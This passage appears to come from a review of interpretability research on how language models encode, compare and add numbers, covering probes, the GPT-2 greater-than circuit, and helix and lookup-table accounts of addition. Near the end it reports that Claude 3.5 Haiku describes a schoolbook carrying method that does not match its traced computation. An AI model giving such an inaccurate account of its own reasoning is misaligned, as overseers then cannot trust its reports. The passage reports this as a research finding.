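All three methods become less accurate as the two numbers get closer, but at different points. Comparing two magnitude predictions becomes less reliable once the numbers differ by less than a factor of 2, and is no better than guessing when they are within about 15% of each other. The log-ratio probe is more accurate at every distance, though it also fails for very close pairs. The classification probe performs about as well as the log-ratio probe in three of the models and is much more accurate on close pairs in the other four.

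By this measure, a magnitude code would be of little use for numbers as close as 9.8 and 9.11, though its precision depends on the data. The magnitude probe's median error for Mistral-7B was 2.3% on whole numbers in mixed notation and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. A probe trained on both notations worked well on both, but one trained only on ordinary notation explained just 56% of the variation in the logarithms of numbers in scientific notation. A probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for numbers in ordinary notation. The model therefore doesn't seem to convert every numeral into one common code for size.

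### Training with the probe

Across the seven models, those with more accurate probes in their first three layers also tended to give more correct answers. Yuchi and colleagues tested whether this link was causal by fine-tuning each model on the 8,000 training pairs. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case inside the attention heads. One version of the training rewarded only the correct written answer. The other minimised a combined loss:

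*L* = *L*(answer) + 0.02 × *L*(probe)

The second term is the error of a classification probe placed about 90% of the way through the layers. Reducing this error pushes that layer and earlier ones towards vectors from which the probe can predict the correct result of the comparison.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of stated answers from 57.33% to 91.61%, and adding the probe loss raised it a further 3.22 percentage points, to 94.83%. The total improvement over the base models was therefore 37.5 points, although the paper's abstract describes the 3.22-point gain as the improvement over the base models.

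About half of the 3.22-point average gain comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained 11.13 points. The other six gained 1.9 on average. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered ten fewer of the 1,600 questions correctly with the probe loss, too small a difference to show that the probe loss harmed it.

Ordinary fine-tuning also brought the models' accuracy to within five points of the probes' average. Most of the original gap disappeared once the models had trained on the same examples as the probes. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to report a comparison that their hidden states already contained, or to make the comparison in a new way, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

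The probe loss is a stronger candidate for a repair that depends on understanding the model, because it beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in six of seven models. But it also gives the model the correct answer a second time, at an earlier layer, which might help regardless of how the model encodes numbers. Training the same layer to predict something unrelated to size would have been a useful control. Yuchi and colleagues also tried adding a loss for the magnitude probe, but it brought no improvement, perhaps because magnitudes were already so easy to read on this dataset. The gain therefore came from strengthening the model's representation of the comparison rather than of each number's size. All the test questions had the same wording as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain carries over to other prompts.

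### Why a successful probe does not show use

A linear probe can do part of the calculation itself. It computes a weighted sum, which is enough to compare two sizes because log₂(*a*/*b*) equals log₂ *a* − log₂ *b*. If attention heads have copied both sizes to the end of the question, a probe there can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. The classification probes that stayed accurate on close pairs are better evidence that those four models compare the numbers, since the separate magnitudes were too noisy to explain that accuracy. But they don't show that the comparison affects the answer.

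A model can also encode information that no later component uses. Zhu and colleagues showed this in Mistral-7B, which reads 5678 one digit at a time. A probe can recover the whole number from the vector at the 8. They gave the model the sum 5678 + 1234 and, at layer 8, replaced that vector with the one from the last digit of 9999. The model answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. If the later layers had used the whole value, it would have answered 11233, which is 9999 + 1234. The replacement changed only the last digit of the number being added, although a probe would have read 9999 from the new vector.

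Cacioli found a similar mismatch in Llama-3-8B with questions such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight. Pushing the vectors along the size direction at layer 5 shifted the model's answer probabilities by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushing in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. These results are tentative because 26 numbers can't determine a unique direction in 4,096 dimensions, and later layers might use size in a way that pushing along a single direction doesn't affect.

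Other interventions do change comparisons. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, when models compared entities by a numerical attribute, altering the part of the hidden state that encoded the attribute changed the outcome in three models. This is evidence that models use a linear code for size in some comparisons. The questions relied on facts about entities, however, and when the numerals are in the prompt, a model could compare their digits directly.

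### Digits and size together

A vector with 4,096 dimensions has room for both digit and size codes, since three circular digits take up six dimensions and a logarithm takes up one. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B has both, at different stages of an addition. Replacing the vector at one input digit changed the sum as if only that digit had changed. Later in the calculation, at the position where the model produces its answer, pushing along the direction for the size of the result raised the answer in up to 73% of cases. The push was crude, changing 6455 to 12515 in one example, and any increase counted as a success.

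In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of characters one must change, add or remove to turn one number into the other. Together, the two measures explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 61% for logarithmic distance alone and 21% for edit distance. Separate linear probes recovered each distance from the same vector in Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.92 for logarithmic distance and 0.65 for edit distance.

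The context changed the balance between them. Edit distance alone explained 16% of the variation when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and 31% when it marked them as text strings. The prompt format similarly affected whether Llama-3.1-8B treated 9.11 as the larger number in the decimal question.

Marjieh and colleagues also found that similarity between written numbers can lead to wrong decisions. They asked models which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration, such as 685 or 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with more matching digits, here 685, in 37% of such three-digit questions and 47% of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in less than 0.5% of questions at both lengths. Edit distance is a rough stand-in for the code that Levy and Geva describe, because it puts 1 as far from 2 as from 9. The group also didn't alter the models'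 internal vectors, so they didn't establish that the string information caused the mistakes.

The most recent causal test, *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), studied Gemma4-12B just before it writes the first digit of a sum or difference below 100. It found 22 directions that largely control the answer. Nine determine which digit the model writes next, and the output layer doesn't use the other thirteen at that point. When the researchers swapped only the coordinates along those thirteen between answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, the first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit became the other answer's.

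Gemma therefore prepares more of the answer than the next digit. Juan and colleagues interpret the hidden part as an abstract code for the whole number. But the answers have only two digits, so a stored second digit would affect the output in the same way as a stored whole number, and the swap doesn't distinguish between them. Longer answers would test this better, because changing the number's size would then have a different effect from changing one later digit.

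*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, reports nearly identical wave-like codes across model families. Such a code could represent both a number's last digit, using a wave that repeats every ten numbers, and its approximate size, using a longer wave.

None of these experiments changes the digits and the size separately while a model compares two written numbers, so they can't show which code decides the answer. Most of them also use whole numbers. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* that linear models recovered values from embeddings less accurately as the number of decimal places grew. In Llama-3.1, the 11 in 9.11 is the same token as the whole number 11 and enters the first layer as the same vector, so the model has to use the preceding decimal point to work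 out that it means eleven hundredths.

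## How models compare two numbers

A model can encode two numbers without comparing them. Researchers have traced how attention heads and MLPs make the comparison in several models. The first, in 2023, was GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 incomplete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its next-token probabilities. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so the model completes the end year with a single two-digit token, and any token from 33 to 99 makes sense. The test sentences used 120 nouns and left out years that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as 1700.

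The score is the probability on later years minus the probability on all other two-digit years:

score = Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > YY − Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ YY

Here YY is the last two digits of the start year, and *p*(*y*) is the probability of the two-digit token *y*. Suppose that, after 1732, a model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | 31 | 32 | 33 | 40 | 60 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
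| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If "anything else" contains no two-digit years, the score is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. A model that wrote 99 every time would score 1 without comparing anything, so Hanna and colleagues also measured how sharply the probability rises at the start year. This sharpness is *p*(YY + 1) − *p*(YY − 1), or 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 in this example. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on the main score and 6.0% on sharpness, and its most likely end year was always valid.

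The group used path patching to find the responsible components. This method replaces a component's output only along chosen connections, whereas ordinary activation patching replaces it everywhere. The replacement output came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of years after 01, including many wrong ones, so the score falls if that connection matters.

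Numbering the twelve layers from 0, the circuit works as follows:

1. The first few layers process the token 32 at its own position.
2. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 read that position and copy the start year to the last position of the prompt. Their output raises the logit of 32 itself.
3. MLP 8 processes this information and acts mainly through the MLPs after it. Patching its direct connection to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its connections through later MLPs lowered it by 39%.
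4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after 32. MLP 11 raises roughly the next fifty years, which keeps the event from lasting too long.

Hanna and colleagues then gave the circuit the sentence with the real start year and every other connection in the model the 01 sentence. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for this task, and the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

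Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed pattern to the logits, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker. A neuron that raises the logits for years above 60, for example, can't switch to years above 20 when the start year changes. The model therefore has to add up many neurons' patterns to get the right cut-off. In MLP 10, summing the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of greater-than, and adding more neurons makes it sharper.

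The group couldn't determine how these neurons encode numbers. The vectors entering the MLPs were clearly ordered by start year, but ablating the dimensions that showed this order had little effect on performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### When GPT-2 makes the wrong comparison

The same circuit works in some other sentences. With everything else ablated, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of years in ascending order, but adding one more MLP and two more attention heads raised this to 90.3%.

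But GPT-2 also uses its greater-than circuit when the answer should be smaller. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still favours endings above 32. It makes the same mistake with dates such as 732 BC, where the later year has the lower number. Path patching showed that the greater-than circuit was producing these answers.

GPT-2 fails differently on "1732 is smaller than 17". A correct completion would be a larger number, which the circuit could produce, but GPT-2 repeats 32 using a different set of heads and MLPs.

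In both cases, the components that compare years may be working normally while the model fails to use them in the right context. Strengthening the circuit would make the answers to "ended … started" worse, and weakening it would make GPT-2 worse at sentences it now completes correctly. A repair would have to change whatever determines when the circuit is active, which Hanna and colleagues did not identify.

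The decimal error may have a similar cause, if the model correctly applies the rule for version numbers in the wrong context.

### Other analyses of GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues left open whether GPT-2 has learned something like a general rule or a table of memorised answers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds some evidence. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the MLPs' outputs with a small number of active features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They then picked out the features that most influenced the completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

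They found several quite different kinds:

- One feature favours end years above about 60, largely regardless of the start year.
- Another responds only to start years from 06 to 14 and favours end years from about 10 to 30.
- Another responds only to the start year 11 and favours numbers close to it.
- A parity feature responds to odd start years and favours even end years. In ordinary text it is also active before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".
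- One influential feature favours small numbers, which works against the correct answer.

The narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table more than a general rule, but they may be over-represented because Goodfire selected all of them with a single prompt whose start year was 11. The feature that responds only to 11 in the test sentences is also active before many other small numbers in ordinary text. The transcoder only approximates GPT-2, so some of its features may not correspond to anything GPT-2 uses.

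Other methods divide the circuit differently. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits attention heads into separate directions and reports that one direction in head 1 of layer 9 always gave its highest attention score to the start year. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reduces GPT-2's comparison to two attention heads, although Hanna and colleagues had concluded that the MLPs do the comparing. The two accounts could be compatible if those heads supply most of the information the MLPs need. But researchers would choose different components to repair depending on which method they trusted.

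### Comparing a price with two limits

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied comparison in Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. A typical prompt was an instruction to say yes only if an item cost between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. All the amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly.

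Wu and colleagues studied how a model decides whether a price falls between two limits. They started with four possible algorithms instead of searching for attention heads, and tested which of the algorithms matched the model's internal vectors. One algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both are true. Another finds the midpoint between the limits and measures how far the price is from it. All four give the right answer to every question, so the model's answers alone can't show which one it uses.

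The test looks for a part of the model's vector that behaves like one step in an algorithm. Suppose the task is to check whether a price falls between 1.30 and 8.55. A price of 9.50 passes the lower check but fails the upper one, while 3.50 passes both. If the researchers have found the part of the vector that stores the result of the upper check, copying it from the 3.50 run into the 9.50 run should change the answer from no to yes. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts. The method uses training examples to learn which part of the vector to swap.

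| Proposed algorithm | Step swapped | Best interchange accuracy | Approximate accuracy with a random part of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-limit check | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two checks | Results of both checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance from midpoint | The midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole interval | The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits fit the model best. By about layer 10, the model has the results of these checks at a position a few tokens after the price, and it later copies them to the last position. The match held under new conditions. A part of the vector found with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51, and changing the answers from yes and no to true and false made almost no difference.

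This check on new conditions matters because a flexible search can find patterns by chance. In a LLaMA model with random weights, which couldn't do the task, the method still reached an interchange accuracy of up to 0.69. This fell to zero in the robustness tests, while Alpaca's accuracy remained high.

Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Interchange accuracy for the two-check algorithm was 0.71, and high scores appeared in much the same layers and positions as before (correlation 0.84). They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer. If so, a small correction near the end might be enough to fix these errors. The evidence is only moderate, though, because 0.71 is no higher than a rejected algorithm scored on ordinary questions. The group had also excluded limits less than 2.50 or more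 than 7.50 dollars apart because the model made errors there, so the study left out many of its mistakes.

### Yes-or-no questions in six newer models

Bhardia and colleagues looked for comparison circuits in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about four-digit numbers, and all six scored at least 98.1%.

The table shows the two heads with the largest patching effects in each model, with effect sizes in brackets. The last column shows where a plot of the vectors' two main directions of variation first separated the Yes questions from the No questions.

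| Model | Accuracy | Most influential head | Next head | Yes and No separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | Layer 17, head 1 (0.32) | Layer 17, head 11 (0.28) | After layer 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | Layer 24, head 5 (0.37) | Layer 24, head 7 (0.20) | After layer 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | Layer 22, head 5 (0.33) | Layer 23, head 0 (0.17) | After layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | Layer 18, head 15 (0.22) | Layer 20, head 1 (0.13) | After layer 18 |
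| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | Layer 15, head 4 (0.23) | Layer 13, head 21 (0.09) | By layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 99.8% | Layer 25, head 8 (0.08) | Layer 38, head 14 (0.07) | Partly by layer 18 |

The clearest circuit is in Qwen2.5-3B. Head 12 in layer 20 feeds heads 5 and 7 in layer 24, which write a Yes or No signal at the last position. Path patching gave effects of 0.15 for the connection to head 5 and 0.10 for the one to head 7. Head 5 has the largest effect on a neuron in layer 30 that favours Yes, and head 7 has the largest effect on a neuron in layer 31 that favours No.

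Steering either layer-24 head has a roughly proportional effect, which suggests that the heads add to a running total instead of acting as an on-off switch. These two heads were also the most influential for pairs of two-digit numbers and pairs of eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues describe this structure as consistent across the four Qwen models, but the evidence is stronger for the presence of a strong late head than for the connections around it. In Qwen3-1.7B, one head in layer 15 feeds the two main heads in layer 17, much as in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest reported connection has an effect of only 0.02 and starts from head 6 of layer 22, although patching had singled out head 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest connection has an effect of 0.06 and bypasses the most influential head.

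The group reports that the signal appears earlier in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen and is spread over more heads. Gemma fits this description, since several of its heads have similarly small effects. But in Llama the top head's effect is 2.6 times that of the next, a larger lead than in any of the Qwen models. The stronger evidence that Llama differs is that the Yes and No questions separate by layer 13, two layers before its top head. Llama 3's tokenizer is also the only one that groups digits, splitting 1923 into 192 and 3.

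Most of the questions could probably be answered from the first digits alone. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1000 to 9999, eight pairs in nine would differ in the first digit, and a model that compared only first digits and guessed on ties would score about 94%. All six models did better, so they must use later digits too, but patching effects averaged over such questions mainly reflect the easy cases. In every model, changing the information at the first token of either number measurably affected the answer, though that token can't show whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, because both numbers start with 9.

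### Where Qwen makes the comparison

Bhardia and colleagues argue that the late Qwen heads create the greater-than signal, because the vectors entering those layers don't yet separate Yes from No. But an attention head can also copy a result already computed at an earlier position. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of an earlier comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of one of the models Bhardia and colleagues studied.

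They asked the model to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". It was right for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. The proposed mechanism has four stages:

1. By the end of layer 13, the vector at each number encodes its size along a single direction.
2. Head 14 in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second number.
3. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers. Some of them compare the numbers within such a range.
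4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results. Their output indicates which number is larger for any pair.

After the copying step, the relevant part of the vector at the second number is

*x* = *v*₁ *f*₁(*y*₁) + *v*₂ *f*₂(*y*₂)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two numbers, *f*₁ and *f*₂ convert them to positions on a scale, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are directions in the model's vector space. The directions are almost perpendicular, so adding the two terms doesn't mix up the numbers. Together they define a plane, on which a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is.

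This process outputs the position of the larger number rather than its value. When Hindupur and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, and the model then took the first number from the new prompt. Later layers must therefore look up the number at that position separately, and a fault in that step could produce a wrong answer after a correct comparison.

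To test the twelve neurons, the group held them at their old values while changing the numbers on the plane. The change then influenced the answer much less. As a control, the group held twelve random neurons instead. The comparison therefore probably takes place mainly in layers 14 and 15, at the second number, and the layer-18 head in Bhardia and colleagues' study probably carries the result to the end of the prompt. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the model, so nobody has yet confirmed this connection.

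Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these components are sufficient to change the answer. Other parts of the model may still produce the answer if these components are removed. The two numbers in each patching test also had different first digits, so the first digit alone was enough to choose between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model compares sizes or digits when the numbers are close.

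When the model compares three numbers, it records at the second number whether that number is larger than the first, and at the third whether that number is the largest so far. An attention head later combines these records to identify the largest of the three.

### Similar steps in different components

GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B use broadly the same method, in which attention heads bring the two numbers together and MLP neurons compare them. The specific components vary much more between models, even when the models perform equally well.

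Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about one billion active parameters on sentences like those in the GPT-2 study. For each model, Xu chose the five heads whose attention patterns best fitted the greater-than task and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, by 1 point in OLMo 1B and by 5 points in OLMoE. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any model.

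The heads chosen for Pythia clearly matter, since random heads did not produce the same fall. OLMo may still have a comparison circuit despite the small effect, because its important components may have different attention patterns or may be MLPs, which the test didn't alter. In OLMoE, the most important heads for this task attended to the previous token. OLMo and OLMoE didn't develop the same circuit, even though the same developers trained them on similar data.

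Size doesn't explain the differences either. *Beyond Patching* found five heads and a group of late MLPs involved in comparison in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) attributes differences in circuit concentration to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their learned matrices. Across six models, it found that three types of circuit were concentrated in one or two heads in models with grouped-query attention and more diffuse in models without it. Grouped-query attention can't explain the differences in Bhardia and colleagues' study, because all six of their models use it.

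### Using these circuits for repair

The studies include few model errors that could guide a repair. An accuracy of 99.8% on 1,000 questions leaves two wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made none on its two-digit pairs. Researchers choose tasks that a model does well because they need consistent behaviour to explain. A circuit found this way shows how the model reaches correct answers, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it also produces the wrong ones. Alpaca's 1,000 wrong answers are the closest these studies come to such a test.

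None of these experiments includes a pair like 9.8 and 9.11. The GPT-2 sentences use two-digit tokens from the same century, the later studies compare whole numbers of equal length, and the prices in the Alpaca study all have two decimal places. In each case, a model can find the larger number by comparing digits from the left until two differ, so the experiments don't show how it compares numbers of different lengths.

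Patching activations between "Is 9.8 > 9.11?" and "Is 9.80 > 9.11?" could show where the error begins. If it begins before the model compares the numbers, a repair should change how the model reads the decimals. If the model reads them correctly but its comparison neurons give the wrong result, those neurons are a better target. If the comparison is correct but the model outputs the wrong answer, the repair belongs in later layers. Sandoval's correction for the decimal question acts at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, before the point where Bhardia and colleagues saw Yes and No separate in the older Llama 3. This is consistent with a fault in reading the decimals, although the prompts and model versions differ.

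A repair that works in one model may have to be worked out again for each other model. Qwen2.5-3B writes its yes-or-no signal in layer 24, but Qwen3-1.7B, which has only 28 layers, writes it in layer 17, so copying layer and head numbers from one to the other would be meaningless. A method for finding the right components could still transfer if it also works in models such as Gemma, where no single head has much influence.

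## How models add and multiply

Language models add numbers in roughly the same way they compare them. Attention heads bring the numbers together at one position, and MLPs there turn them into a result. Researchers broadly agree on this outline, but they describe what the MLPs do in different ways, and each description suggests a different repair.

### From the operands to the answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and each answer was a single token, so the model had to compute it in one pass. The group patched each component with activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved.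 In Llama 3 8B, the calculation has three stages:

1. The first MLP processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads copy information to the last position. Each of them copies from only one place, either a number or the operator.
3. MLPs in the middle and late layers raise the logit of the answer at the last position. A linear probe could read the answer there accurately only from layer 16 onwards, halfway through the model.

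To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(none)) / (*N*(model) − *N*(none))

Here *N* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and *N*(none) is its value when averages replace every component. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations, but this isn't its accuracy, because *N* can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, *N* is 0.96. The group also used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the score doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

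### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs. For each operation, roughly 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation, so repairing the addition neurons might do little for multiplication.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responds to every pair of numbers. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and mostly pass information to later layers.

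Several of these patterns together can identify the answer, though no single one can. The table shows how four neurons could select 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 if each added 1 to the logits of the numbers that match its pattern. The first neuron is the one in layer 24, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Neuron responds to | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
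| Two even numbers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 140 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The correct answer has the support of only one more neuron than the next candidate. If the last neuron did not activate, 158 and 168 would tie, and the model could easily be off by 10.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a pattern if more than 60% of the prompts that it should respond to overlapped with those that activated it most. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation this way. A high share is to be expected, because they had drawn up the list of patterns by looking at the neurons' activations. Two ablation experiments provide stronger evidence:

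- **By pattern.** The group set all the neurons for one pattern to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts.
- **By prompt.** The group used the numbers and the correct answer to predict which neurons should matter for each prompt, and ablated those. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

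The group then compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of suitable neurons does not explain the errors. But together these neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit, either because some failed to respond or because they raised the right token too weakly. This evidence is limited because the difference was small and the measure leaves out how much the same neurons raised the wrong answer's logit.

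On this account, a repair would have to strengthen different neurons for different sums, which would be hard to do with a single steering vector. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture instead of steering, but they tested neither change. Zhang and colleagues retrained attention heads in LLaMA2-7B, which changes the information that reaches these neurons but not the neurons' own weights.

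### Numbers on a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) looked for Fourier features in a model's vectors. These are components that rise and fall at a fixed interval as the number being represented increases. One with a period of 10, for example, has the same value for 6, 16 and 26. The study found that these features were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 given extra training on arithmetic, but it had only preliminary evidence for larger models without such training.

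Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and modelled the vector for a number *a* as

*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The matrix *C*, fitted by regression, converts nine coordinates into a full vector. One coordinate is the number itself, and the other eight are a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. With only one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix.

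To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59 it works as follows:

| Period | Angle per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
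| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |

All four circles repeat after 100, so the linear coordinate is needed to distinguish 95 from 195. The period-100 circle could give the last two digits by itself if it were perfectly accurate, but an error of 4° shifts its result by about one. The same error on the period-10 circle is too small to change the last digit.

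In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The rotation itself would need a calculation such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model performs this multiplication. They inferred the rotation from these layers' inputs and outputs.

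Patching experiments give better evidence that the model uses the helix itself. Patching GPT-J's real vector for the first number into a run with a different number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by up to 7.21, compared with up to 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the vector, made by principal component analysis, and up to 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the formula isn't so flexible that it could fit anything. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so it doesn't capture everything the model encodes about a number.

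The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's more complex MLPs may use additional methods. The account fits the most accurate of the three models least well. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number as the answer to an addition problem, it was too small by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too large by exactly 10 in 27.9%. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too small (such as 85 for 36 + 59), because sums with this error were not significantly more likely than others to need a carry from the units. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute these errors to the last stage, where the model converts the helix into logits. GPT-J's logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so 85 and 105 also have high logits when the answer is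 95. The logits are also generally higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why 85 is a more common mistake than 105.

If this is right, a repair to GPT-J should leave the addition unchanged and make the late MLPs better at separating adjacent tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not try this. This repair also wouldn't help with wrong answers that contain no number.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

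In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds 36 and 59, and found a similar division of labour. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder like the one Goodfire trained on GPT-2. It produces a graph of the features that influence the answer to one prompt.

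The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that computes its last digit. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a "lookup table" feature that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the first path puts the sum between 90 and 98, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

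This works without a separate carrying step, but only if the size estimate is precise enough. The tens digits alone show that the answer lies between 80 and 98, which leaves both 85 and 95 possible. To exclude 85, the size path also needs at least rough information about the units digits. Too vague an estimate would produce errors of exactly 10, as in GPT-J. The natural repair would be to sharpen the estimate instead of changing the last-digit path.

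When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Its training text contains many such explanations, and it can reproduce one without access to its own calculation. Asking a model to explain a wrong answer is therefore a poor way to find out what to repair.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the tracing, since the company doesn't release the model's weights. The transcoder also only approximates the real MLPs.

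### Whether the accounts conflict

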